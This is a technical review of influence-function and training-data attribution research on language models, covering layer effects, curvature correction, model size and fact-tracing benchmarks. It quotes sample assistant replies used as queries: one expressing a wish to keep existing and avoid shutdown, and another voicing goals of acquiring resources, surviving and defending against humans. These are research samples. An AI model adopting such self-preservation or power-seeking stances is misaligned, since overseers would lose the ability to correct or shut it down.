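The most influential layers also varied with the kind of query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and memorised quotations, and in the middle layers for arithmetic, programming and translation. For role-playing queries, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some at both ends of the network. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers. Results for the 810-million-parameter model were roughly similar but less consistent, with no clear pattern for maths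 and programming queries. A method that uses only the last layer to save computation would therefore miss most of the influence on an arithmetic query, and would tend to make the model look more dependent on shared words than it is.

Grosse and colleagues use the same difference in what lower and upper layers do to explain why influence depends on the order in which two names appear. A later section discusses this order effect.

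### Shared words in the model's activations

The account so far suggests that activations become less tied to particular words in higher layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this holds, using sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that keeps most of the original's words but changes its meaning. A layer passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

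In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the tendency to confuse shared words with shared meaning became weaker in later layers but never disappeared. Instruction tuning improved only the later layers. Two models trained to produce text embeddings were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but still performed poorly when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

When the researchers summarised a sentence by the activation at its last token instead of an average over all tokens, the models did consistently worse on one of the two datasets and more often comparably on the other. Influence scores compare individual positions, so the last-token results are probably the better guide to the activation similarity in those scores.

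The middle layers fit the account above poorly. Rizwan and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to recover the current token from each layer's activations. The token was easy to recover in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again in later layers. Performance on several tests of meaning, including retrieval and sentence similarity, dipped at roughly 40 to 60 percent of the model's depth. Confusion between paraphrases and distractors was also most frequent around the middle. If the layers progressed cleanly from words to meaning, the middle layers should have done well on these tests.

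This makes the middle-layer influence results harder to interpret, though it does not contradict them. Rizwan and colleagues compared activations alone, without error signals or a curvature correction, and used different models. The error signal may account for the thematic matches, since two positions can push a layer's output the same way even when their activations are only moderately similar. Or the middle layers may return fewer documents with matching phrases simply because token identity is weakest there, which would let any other resemblance count for more. The influence results can't separate these explanations, because Grosse and colleagues report only the combined score for each layer.

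Rizwan and colleagues also found that editing a fact in a model by changing its weights affected how the model handled sentences that shared words with the edited one but had a different meaning. If weight changes affect sentences with shared words in this way, an influence score that ranks documents by shared words may be an accurate description of the model.

### What curvature correction changes

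The curvature correction alters both similarities. The two small matrices that EK-FAC uses for each layer are $A$, the average of $a\,a^{\top}$ over the training data, and $S$, the average of $\delta\,\delta^{\top}$, where the error signals come from next words sampled from the model's own predictions. K-FAC, the simpler approximation that EK-FAC refines, assumes that activations and error signals are independent of each other, so each inverse goes into one of the similarities:

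$$\sum_t \sum_u \big(a_t^{\top} A^{-1} a'_u\big)\,\big(\delta_t^{\top} S^{-1} \delta'_u\big)$$

$A^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of an activation that are large in nearly all text. Suppose activations have two entries, the first always 3 and the second either 1 or −1 depending on the subject. The query and a related document both have activation (3, 1), and an unrelated document has (3, −1). Without the correction, the activation similarities are 10 and 8, so the unrelated document scores almost as high as the related one. The averages of the squared entries are 9 and 1, and dividing the products of matching entries by these averages changes the similarities to 2 and 0.

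$S^{-1}$ does the same for error signals. At the output layer, the entry of $S$ for a word is larger the more often the model assigns that word a non-negligible probability, so common words tend to have larger entries than rare ones. Dividing by $S$ therefore gives a match on a rare word much more weight than a match on "the", as BM25 does. The effect is only approximate in lower layers, and the damping term limits how much the correction can magnify a rare direction.

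Under EK-FAC, which re-estimates the curvature, the score no longer splits exactly into two similarities. The new estimates use whole documents, which may affect topics in particular. Grosse and colleagues expect directions that represent grammatical roles to vary more or less independently from token to token, while directions that represent a document's overall topic stay correlated over long stretches. Error signals that keep pointing the same way add up to high curvature, so the correction would shrink topic directions more than K-FAC would. If so, a document's topical resemblance to the query would count for less, though nobody has measured how much less.

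The greater token overlap under EK-FAC for the inflation query is consistent with this explanation. Grosse and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with plain gradient products on the same 810-million-parameter model, using a query in which an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to live "as long as possible". The top document under EK-FAC was a talk about the 300 Spartans that contains the phrase "as long as possible". The top document under plain gradient products was a transcript of a craft video about folding paper pockets, which had no noticeable relation to the query in wording or meaning.

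Grosse and colleagues attribute the match to the shared phrase. The Spartans knew that they were not coming back, which could be read as a common theme, but they accepted their deaths, and the assistant does the opposite.

A crude treatment of curvature is unlikely to explain the small model's token overlap, since the less accurate method found less overlap. But the search covered only 100,000 documents. Perhaps none of them was about a machine or a person pleading to stay alive, in which case a shared phrase could have been the best match available.

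## Evidence that larger models draw on more abstract documents

The search that returned the Spartans covered only 100,000 documents, but Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million in their main experiments. The top results for the shutdown query on the 810-million-parameter model still had almost nothing to do with machines or survival, while most of those on the 52-billion-parameter model were about one or the other. This contrast recurs across several queries and is the main evidence that larger models draw on more abstract documents.

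### The shutdown query at two sizes

Grosse and colleagues compared four models from one family, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries are replies by an AI assistant, and they used the same replies for every model. To decide how many documents to scan, they first used a variant of BM25 to preselect 10,000 documents per query and noted the ten highest influence scores among them. They then estimated how many documents they would have to scan without preselection to find ten that scored as high. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least twice that.

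In the shutdown query, the assistant says it would "prefer to continue existing and learning", hopes to go on "as long as possible", and notes that its existence depends on "the continuation of this experiment". The small model's top document describes how Anglican churches in America had grown used to existing under their own authority. The next is a news report about an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing". Nine of the top ten documents contain the word "existing", including one about arsenic in Bangladesh's groundwater. The other, a page of spam comments about cannabis oil, contains "as long as" and "I understand".

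The large model's top document is a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to abandon a spaceship and its computer, Hal. Hal has enjoyed working with humans, regrets that they cannot stay, and asks why. In the second document, a man dying of thirst in a desert encounters a snake. Lower-ranked documents include a script for a chatbot that users ask about its feelings, a document about a household assistant that refuses to unlock the front door for its owner, and another about an alien deciding whether humanity may live.

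Some documents on the large model's list still share words with the query. The alien's speech contains the phrase "continue existing", and a commentary on jihadist movements contains "the continuation of". The commentary has no obvious connection with the query's theme. The same is true of two others in the top ten, a dialogue between geometric shapes about a one-dimensional world and a story about a truck sale that goes wrong.

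### Four more queries

In the trade query, a user suggests that the assistant's "helpfulness module" and "harmlessness module" take turns getting their way. The assistant objects that this would encourage a race to the bottom. In another query, a user claims to have a condition that makes true statements read as false, and asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant names Justin Bieber and credits him with making Nickelback the official government band.

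The arithmetic query is a word problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The last query is a Python function for binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Grosse and colleagues gave its variables meaningless names such as A and B so that the names would provide no clues.

| Query | Document shown for the 810-million model | Score | Document shown for the 52-billion model | Score |
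|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Comment on parody and misinformation containing "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Article on designing an AI agent's objectives so that it avoids harm | 0.126 |
| False prime minister | Post about Nickelback's Grammy nomination | 2.570 | Spoof of Brexit set on a Scottish island | 0.096 |
| Arithmetic | Legal text about clips in a fatal lift accident | 0.411 | Worked example of why people's friends have more friends than they do | 0.081 |
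| Binary search | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | 0.149 | Binary search written in Java | 0.015 |

These are not always the top-ranked documents. For the arithmetic query, Grosse and colleagues skipped five results for the small model that just repeat tokens such as "add", and chose the large model's second result. The large model's top result, a solved trigonometry problem, scored 0.083. The Java function ranked third, behind some Python if-else code and a Java sorting algorithm. The skipped results fit the same pattern, so the choice of examples did not create the contrast.

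The contrast continues further down the lists. For the false prime minister query, all of the small model's top 50 documents contain a keyword from it, such as "Nickelback" or "ball-in-a-cup". The large model's top 50 include political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. English documents also gained influence on Korean and Turkish versions of two queries as the models grew, which a later section covers.

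Some of the large model's documents are better evidence of abstract influence than others, because a document is only evidence of it if shared tokens don't explain the score. The article on AI agents shares some wording with the assistant's reply. The article recommends an "explicit reward signal" to reduce harm, and the reply recommends "explicit constraints on harm" and rewarding good behaviour. The worked example about friendship repeatedly uses the word "friends", which also appears in the problem about Natalia and its solution. Anthropic correctly says that this document explains the reasoning for a similar problem, but the shared word may account for part of its score. The Brexit spoof and the Java function are stronger evidence. The spoof contains none of the Bieber reply's distinctive words, and the Java function uses ordinary variable names where the query uses single letters.

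Some of the small model's documents are also hard to classify. In the query about an assistant's goals, the assistant wants to acquire resources, survive, and defend itself against humans "and other hostile agents". The small model's top document is about running a server for the video game Minecraft, where the aim is to gather resources, survive, and fend off "other hostile players". Grosse and colleagues count this as a match on phrases, but it could just as well be a match on goals, with the same goals appearing in a different setting.

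### What the sparsity filter removed

As mentioned earlier, Grosse and colleagues filtered out documents whose influence came from very few tokens. This could have removed documents that ranked highly because of a shared word. Their test uses the list $a$ of the influence contributed by each token in a document, and computes

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}$$

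If $k$ tokens contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 1 for one token, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. The cutoff was two thirds, so the filter removes documents in which one or two tokens account for nearly all of the contribution. A document that matches on a longer phrase, such as "a race to the bottom", can still pass.

The inflation query suggests what the filter removed. Grosse and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to describe top-ranked documents, and those lists include the ones that the filter would remove. The small model's six documents for inflation scored between 0.151 and 0.190, higher than the textbook passage that appears as its top result after filtering, which scored 0.122. Unless the two lists come from different scans, the filter must have removed all six. They include a report on German stocks, a page of Pakistani headlines,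 and an article that compares central bankers' mistakes to an LSD trip. All six mention inflation, but only one clearly refers to the Consumer Price Index.

For the large model, the quiz text that scored 0.055 comes first in both lists, so the filter removed nothing above it. In this case, the filter made the small model look less dependent on single words, and the difference between the models look smaller, than it was. For the binary search query, however, the filter removed the large model's highest-scoring document, which was code for an Apache web server, so the filter's effect can differ between queries.

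### The same completions for every model

A more serious problem is that the small model would probably never have written the replies it was scored on, which came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models. The small model's influence scores therefore measure which documents would make an improbable reply slightly more probable. If the model gives low probabilities to words like "Nickelback", the error signals at those words are large, and documents containing the same words get high scores. The large model can presumably predict more of the reply from its context.

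The results could therefore reflect how well each model predicts these replies. A small model might draw on thematically related documents for text it would produce itself. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern how the pretrained model learned to produce a reply, not why the fine-tuned assistant chose it. They are also unsure how far their conclusions apply to the full-sized assistant. Neither caveat concerns the comparison between model sizes. Scoring each model on its own completions would help settle the question.

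The same problem affects the size of the scores, which in the table are 5 to 27 times lower for the large model. The two models' scores may not be on the same scale, because a completion that is already fairly probable has less log-probability to gain, and the damping term depends on each model's average curvature. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that larger models rely less on any single document.

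The estimates for the small model may also be less accurate. For a word problem about a babysitter's wages, the top document in the crowdworkers' list for this model is about German politics, with a score of 9.924. If a score is the effect of adding one copy of a document, this page would multiply the probability of the babysitting answer by about 20,000. The next five documents are all source code, and the crowdworkers saw no real connection between any of them and the query. One crowdworker did suggest that the dollar signs in some JavaScript might have matched the dollars in the wages. These results look more like estimation errors than evidence of how small models learn.

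Memory limits forced Grosse and colleagues to use a coarser version of EK-FAC for the largest model. On the small language model, this version lowered the agreement with full EK-FAC only slightly. They compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response only for that model and some simpler networks, so they did not directly check accuracy at 52 billion parameters.

### Relevance as judged by readers

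Grosse and colleagues read the documents and described what they saw. They did not measure abstraction, count shared words, or compare the rankings with BM25's. The closest thing to a systematic check is the crowdworker study, which covers six documents for each of seven queries at three model sizes.

The crowdworkers found most of the documents relevant. However, their instructions encouraged them to look for connections by saying that the excerpts might have influenced a chatbot and that the connections could be subtle. One crowdworker, given NASA reports on lava flows, suggested that the model was linking economic inflation with the way lava inflates.

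The trend towards abstraction is less clear in these lists than Anthropic's description of it as "evident throughout the examples we've studied" suggests, even allowing for the documents that the filter would remove. One query is about where a bullet shot straight up would go without gravity or air resistance. The 810-million-parameter model's top document contains almost the same question, and its other five are mostly about physics. The 6.4-billion-parameter model's six documents include an introduction to Bitcoin and two texts about rowing machines. For a query about Mount Doom in *The Lord of the Rings*, the smallest model's documents are all about the books or films, while those of the 6.4-billion-parameter model include a report on sports injuries. The middle-sized model's documents are clearly better than the smallest model's only for the babysitting problem.

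For simple facts, the 52-billion-parameter model's documents are not more abstract either. All six of its documents for the inflation query mention the Consumer Price Index, so they share more of the answer's words than the small model's documents do. They are also more relevant to the query, but here the relevant documents are the ones that contain the answer. For the query about the first president of the United States, the large model's top document has a score of only 0.014. It is about the television series *Doctor Who*, and the only connection the crowdworker found was the word "first". The model probably assigned "George Washington" such a high probability that no document could raise it much, so the ranking may be largely noise.

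### What the scans left out

Grosse and colleagues analyze only the multilayer perceptron layers, and they justify this partly by citing earlier research that located factual knowledge there. This leaves out the embedding layer, so their results probably understate token overlap at every model size.

They also searched only a fraction of the training corpus, and say they probably missed documents with even more influence. A near-copy of the shutdown reply could therefore exist in the unsearched part. They argue that preselection by shared words should find such copies, and that it found none for the assistant's ordinary replies. They also checked that their method can detect copying. For six queries made from famous passages, including the Gettysburg Address, the top-ranked documents contained the exact passage for models of every size.

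This is good evidence that the large model didn't copy the shutdown reply from a single source, but weaker evidence about where the reply came from. Grosse and colleagues interpret the results as support for imitation at a high level of abstraction, a claim that a later section examines.

### Procedures for solving mathematical problems

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided some of these problems. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and had each model's fine-tuned version write its own completions. They divided each influence score by the completion's information content (its negative log-probability) so that improbable completions would not automatically get higher scores. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, drawn from all stages of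 pretraining.

Ruis and colleagues gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the factual set, they chose 20 questions that the model got right and 20 that it got wrong. For the reasoning set, they used two types of question per model, choosing only types that the model solved at least 80 percent of the time. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points, using the same 20 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35-billion-parameter model also solved linear equations.

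Each question has a list of 5 million scores, one per document. If a model solves slope problems by recalling individual examples, a document that helps with one problem should do little for another with different numbers, but if it has learned a method, the same documents should help with all of them. To test this, Ruis and colleagues correlated the lists for every pair of questions. The lists for questions of the same reasoning type were often positively correlated, most strongly for slope problems on the larger model, while those for most pairs of factual questions were not.

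The paper emphasises that the positive correlations are highly significant, with p-values below 0.00000004. But with 5 million documents, even a correlation of about 0.0025 would be that significant if the documents were independent. The evidence therefore depends on the size of the correlations and on the difference between reasoning and factual questions.

Shared wording could also produce such correlations. The arithmetic completions follow the same steps, and a typical one begins "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". A document containing that sentence could raise the probability of many of them, whatever numbers they contain. To test this, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with control questions that look like the reasoning questions but can be answered without reasoning, and mostly found no correlation.

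This makes it unlikely that similar prompts explain the result. It is weaker evidence against similar completions, because the answer to a question that needs no reasoning presumably doesn't contain the standard phrases of a worked solution. Ruis and colleagues inspected examples of pairs with high and low correlations and concluded that the procedure explained most of the correlation and the formatting of the steps explained some of it. A stronger control would keep the phrases of a worked solution and change the mathematics.

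### Answers in the top 500 documents

Ruis and colleagues also searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for each question (the top 0.01 percent) for the answer. For this search, they divided each document's score by the size of its gradient to reduce noise. They used keywords and a larger language model to find candidates, then checked them by hand.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
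|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents, and both answers they found were split up this way.

Ruis and colleagues explain the drop from 55 to 30 percent by noting that the larger model's factual questions were more obscure, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. This is a simpler explanation than the larger model relying less on documents that state the answer. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models.

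The low figures for reasoning could mean that the 5 million documents did not contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the collection and found individual steps outside the top 500 documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems. The model could have drawn on these steps but apparently did not. However, the researchers found a complete answer for only one of the 20 problems, and they found only three steps for slopes and linear equations combined. The claim that the models did not use available answers is therefore reasonably well supported for arithmetic but hardly tested for the other two types.

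The slope problems provide the best evidence of what the models used instead. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 problems on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. One is a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. Another is a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the formula

$$\frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}$$

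These documents share a procedure with the query, but they may also share tokens with it. A worked solution is likely to state this formula before putting in the numbers, and the code contains nearly the same symbols. Ruis and colleagues showed that the influential documents usually lack the answer, but not that they lack the words of the completion, and they did not compare their rankings with BM25's. Their result is evidence that the model does not retrieve stored answers, which is a different claim from saying that the influence is abstract.

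### Rare documents and the limits of the sample

Ruis and colleagues consider the possibility that the models depend on rare documents containing the right worked examples, which a sample of 5 million could have missed. This would reverse their conclusion. It is consistent with their finding that individual documents had less influence per unit of information on reasoning completions than on factual ones.

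They consider it unlikely because the top-ranked documents are clearly relevant, the scores correlate across problems of the same type, and the controls show no such pattern. They also doubt that a model would need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. The last argument is persuasive for arithmetic. The others show that the models use general procedures, but rare examples outside the sample could also help.

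On the larger model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. This fits Ruis and colleagues' account less well, because influence should be spread more evenly if reasoning draws on a broader set of documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual questions over many documents. They also acknowledge that noise could be responsible, since the top document for the most extreme reasoning question was unrelated to the question.

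Unlike the 2023 study, the study by Ruis and colleagues has some support from retraining. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension tasks, removed the documents with the most influence on its accuracy, and trained it again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This test covers only fine-tuning data, and retraining without selected pretraining documents remains too expensive at this scale.

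### Opposite readings of the 2023 results

The study of mathematical reasoning mainly compares types of question, and its models differ in size by a factor of 5, compared with 64 between the smallest and largest of the 2023 models. It therefore doesn't replicate the earlier size comparison. On the slope problems, the larger model returned explanations of the method for more questions, but these came from only 8 different documents in its top 100 lists, compared with 18 for the smaller model. This is consistent with the larger model reusing a few good explanations, but a comparison of two models on 20 problems can't establish a trend. Outside researchers can't repeat either study exactly, because the pretraining data are private.

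Later papers have used the 2023 study to support opposite conclusions. Ruis and colleagues cite it for the finding that larger models rely on more abstractly related data, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues cite it for the role of surface features. The second summary fits the smallest model best, but it also fits the largest model when the completion is a famous quotation.

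## Evidence that top-ranked documents mostly share words with the query

The evidence for token overlap comes mainly from fact tracing, the task of finding the training documents that taught a model a particular fact. Facts are convenient because researchers can label in advance which documents state them, then use those labels to compare an attribution method with BM25, which uses no information about the model.

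### The first fact-tracing benchmark

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) took about 448,000 sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each annotated with the facts it states. They hid one of the names in a fact to make fill-in-the-blank examples, and fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters, on them. The queries put the same facts into template sentences, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___". They kept only queries that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, so the fine-tuning examples had presumably taught it the answer.

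The study compared BM25 with two methods that use the model. One was TracIn, applied to fine-tuning checkpoints with every gradient rescaled to the same length, and the other compared the model's internal activations. Scoring every sentence with these two methods would have taken too much compute, so each ranked a shortlist of all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random ones. The shortlist leaves out most of the wrong sentences, which can only help TracIn and the activation method.

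The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence for each query, so a query scores 1/2 if that sentence comes second. BM25 scored 0.776, activation similarity 0.643 and TracIn 0.486. Using checkpoints from pretraining instead of from fine-tuning raised TracIn's score to 0.624, and adding the activation scores to that version gave 0.677. Akyürek and colleagues had tuned activation similarity and TracIn extensively but had not tuned BM25.

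However, TracIn's mistakes also involved shared words. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" (the answer is piano), its top three sentences were about Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray, and Leighton Road Evangelical Church. BM25's top three were all versions of one sentence about a piano piece by the composer Kenneth Leighton. BM25 did better here because it matched more of the right words, so a method that does worse than BM25 hasn't necessarily found anything more abstract.

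Both model-based methods worked best when using only the embedding layer. Akyürek and colleagues infer that much of activation similarity's success comes from similar wording. For TracIn, choosing the layer with the best retrieval score also meant choosing one that favors documents sharing tokens with the query.

### Made-up facts

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the Wikipedia facts favoured BM25 for two reasons. First, the queries and the sentences usually use the same names for things. Second, mT5 had already been pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the facts, in which case fine-tuning on them would produce only small gradients, a problem they call saturation.

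A second dataset therefore uses made-up facts about made-up entities. Each entity has a number for a name and appears in four forms, such as "entity-4", "4-entity", "entity-IV" and "IV-entity", and each relation has two phrasings. On this dataset, TracIn scored 1.000, activation similarity 0.996 and BM25 0.877. On average, 99.5 percent of TracIn's top ten examples were correct, compared with 52.0 percent of BM25's.

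Both methods had a higher reciprocal rank here than on the Wikipedia facts, but TracIn improved more and overtook BM25. This suggests that saturation had lowered TracIn's reciprocal rank on the Wikipedia facts, although the two datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

Most of TracIn's top ten examples probably used a different form from the query for at least one name. Each query had about 62 correct examples, and if the four forms are evenly spread, only about four of those would use the query's forms for both names. Fine-tuning had taught the model that "entity-4" and "IV-entity" are the same thing, and its gradients apparently reflected this.

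### TrackStar

Chang and colleagues moved the comparison to pretraining. They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages with 160 billion tokens, and traced 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, turns the gradient of each text $z$ into a shorter list of numbers:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

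$V$ holds the typical squared size of each weight's gradient, which the training algorithm already tracks. Dividing by the square root of $V$ stops a few weights with consistently large gradients from dominating the score. $P$ is a random projection that compresses each gradient from billions of entries to 65,536. Even so, the compressed gradients for all of C4 take up 87 terabytes.

$R$ corrects for curvature. Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the training passages and partly from the queries, so that it also shrinks directions that all the queries share. Without this step, passages that matched only the query template, such as "is located in the following country", kept ranking at the top. The method then rescales each list to length 1 and multiplies the query's list by the document's. It leaves out the embedding layer's weights, so that layer's exact token matching cannot explain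 the results.

One search covered 19.6 million labelled Wikipedia sentences, and the other covered all 365 million passages in C4. In the table, retrieval is the mean reciprocal rank of the first document that states the fact. Effect is the tail-patch score described earlier, the average change in the answer's probability after one more training step on a top-ten document.

| Method | Retrieval, Wikipedia | Effect, Wikipedia | Retrieval, C4 | Effect, C4 |
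|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko, a text embedding model | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 is much better at finding documents that state the fact, but the documents TrackStar finds raise the probability of the answer more than twice as much as BM25's. Even the Wikipedia sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 percent. Chang and colleagues report that *TRAK* (2023), an earlier gradient-based method, gave a similar result for facts learned in fine-tuning.

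They also show that a method can score much higher on a shortlist than on the full corpus. In their replication, TRAK scored 0.401 when each query had 300 wrong candidates and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

The tail-patch test somewhat favours gradient-based methods, because one training step moves the weights roughly along the document's gradient, which is close to what TrackStar measures. The test still differs from the score. Gradient products without rescaling or the $R$ correction ought to predict the effect of a step well, yet the documents they selected from C4 raised the answer's probability by only 0.04 percent. A more serious limitation is that the test measures what the finished model would learn from a document, which may differ from what the model learned from it during training.

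### Documents that state a fact without teaching it

A sentence that states a fact about two named things usually contains both names. Names tend to be rare words, so BM25 gives them most of the weight, and few unrelated documents contain both. BM25 can therefore find documents that entail the fact without representing their meaning.

Words the model already predicts well add little to a passage's score, so a sentence stating a fact the model has learned can have less effect than a passage that repeats the answer where the model didn't predict it. Chang and colleagues suspect that this saturation helps explain why TrackStar found fewer entailing passages for the most common facts. For a query about the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, TrackStar's top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

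Most of the documents that TrackStar ranks highly share a name with the query. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40 percent of the top ten documents stated the fact, and another 40 percent matched at least part of one name. Across all queries, 62 percent of the top ten documents contained at least part of the answer. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts, which fits the earlier suggestion that the model guesses from names when it knows little about a person.

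Some of this overlap therefore probably reflects how the model learned. A model that guesses someone's birthplace from their first name has learned from text about other people with that name. The tail-patch results don't establish this for partial matches, though, because they average over all ten documents. Some of the ten are noise, such as the passage advertising a podcast about comics that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was formed.

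### Fact tracing in larger models

TrackStar's retrieval scores improved as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as each model trained on more text. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on documents that state the fact. They do not claim that influence and entailment converge, because even on the largest model the labelled sentences had less effect than the text TrackStar retrieved.

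The choice of queries may account for part of the trend. The three models correctly completed 16.3, 28.0 and 32.4 percent of the prompts in the larger pool from which the queries came. For each query, TrackStar traced the correct answer whether or not the model would have given it. If a model never learned a fact, its top-ranked documents must support the answer in some other way. Smaller models presumably have more queries about facts they never learned. Comparing only queries that all three models answer correctly would show how much of the trend remains.

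The inflation query in the 2023 study showed the same trend, although the trend seems to contradict that study's finding that larger models draw on less similar wording, because a document that states a fact will usually share more words with the query than one that doesn't. When the query asks for a fact, documents containing the names should rank highly whether the model has learned the fact or only the string, so fact tracing is a poor way to tell the two cases apart.

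### Overlap within one training example

Some work cited on lexical overlap concerns words shared by two sentences within a training example, rather than words shared by a query and a training document. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) studies BERT models trained to label the sentiment of a sentence or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the second task, each training example is a pair of sentences, and models often learn the shortcut of labeling a pair "follows" when its sentences have many words in common.

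In one test pair, the first sentence is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the second is "The secretary encouraged the manager". In the most helpful training example, both sentences are "Because you're having fun". This example shares no words with the test pair, but in both pairs the second sentence mostly repeats the first, so its influence comes from a shared pattern. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) uses "influence" in the same sense.

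Han and colleagues ran one test of overlap between queries and training examples. They took the word that contributed most to each prediction and checked whether training examples containing it had more influence. These examples generally had more influence for sentiment, but tended to have less for sentence pairs.

They also checked the scores by retraining. For sentence pairs, removing the most helpful tenth of the training data lowered the model's confidence by 11.6 percent on average, while removing a random tenth barely changed it. For sentiment, removing the most helpful tenth lowered confidence by 6.0 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for a random tenth. So in these small classifiers, the scores tracked the training examples' real effects on the model, and whether influential examples shared words with the query depended on the task.

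*OLMoTrace* (2025) also finds training documents that share words with a model's output, but it is designed to search for verbatim matches and does not estimate influence.

### Neighbours in instruction data

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods on tasks beyond fact lookup, using seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension or facts. They inspected the five nearest neighbours of selected training examples under four of the methods: raw gradients, activation similarity, an embedding model and BM25. For each pair of methods and each dataset, they looked at one example on which the two methods agreed most and one on which they agreed least.

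The neighbours chosen by gradients and by the embedding model often shared a structure or type of reply with the original example, but few keywords. In one maths case, the gradient neighbours split the problem into subproblems, as the original did, while the neighbours chosen by activation similarity did not. In the fact dataset, gradient neighbours often had answers in the same semantic category as the original's. In one coding example, however, the gradient neighbours had no apparent connection in meaning to the problem, while most of the embedding model's neighbours were relevant to solving it.

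This evidence comes from inspecting 60 comparisons by hand. Each search covered only 1,000 random documents, so there were few chances to find a close match in wording. The BM25 version unusually treated two documents as similar if both shared words with the same other documents. The inspection also looked for neighbours of training examples, not for documents that influenced a model's own output. Still, ranking by gradients evidently doesn't favour shared keywords on every task, which suggests that fact lookup itself produces much of the overlap in the fact-tracing studies. Some researchers also argue that tracing single queries biases attribution towards wording, as discussed in a later section.

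### Estimator error

A badly estimated score could also put the wrong documents at the top. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly fail on large models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

One experiment used 20 harmful training examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. A method succeeded if the training example it ranked highest for a harmful reply was also harmful. On Llama 2, the three gradient-based methods succeeded between 0.1 and 7.3 percent of the time, below the 8 percent expected from random picks. Activation similarity succeeded 97.7 percent of the time. The gradient-based methods did far better on arithmetic, where they matched a problem to one of the same type at least 94 percent of the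 time on both models.

The failures that Li and colleagues report don't look like word matching. For a reply about insider trading, the top-ranked examples were about recycling paper and linear regression. Activation similarity returned instructions for identity theft, whose prompt begins with the same phrase as the query, "Give step-by-step instructions". Li and colleagues did not test BM25, so shared templates could explain some of the successful method's advantage.

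They also assume that the most influential examples belong to the same class as the query, but training on a harmless list of numbered steps might well make a harmful one more likely. To check influence more directly, they fine-tuned models on the examples that each method selected. The examples chosen by activation similarity worked better for classifying emotions and transforming sentences, but no better for arithmetic. This gives their conclusion some support, though examples of the right class should help with such tasks even if other examples had more influence on the original model.

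Two of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer for the failures are that fine-tuning may not have reached stable weights, which makes the gradients unreliable, and that the curvature correction does almost nothing. They argue that a LoRA-tuned model has no curvature in most directions, so the damping term $\lambda$ dominates and the correction multiplies everything by about $1/\lambda$.

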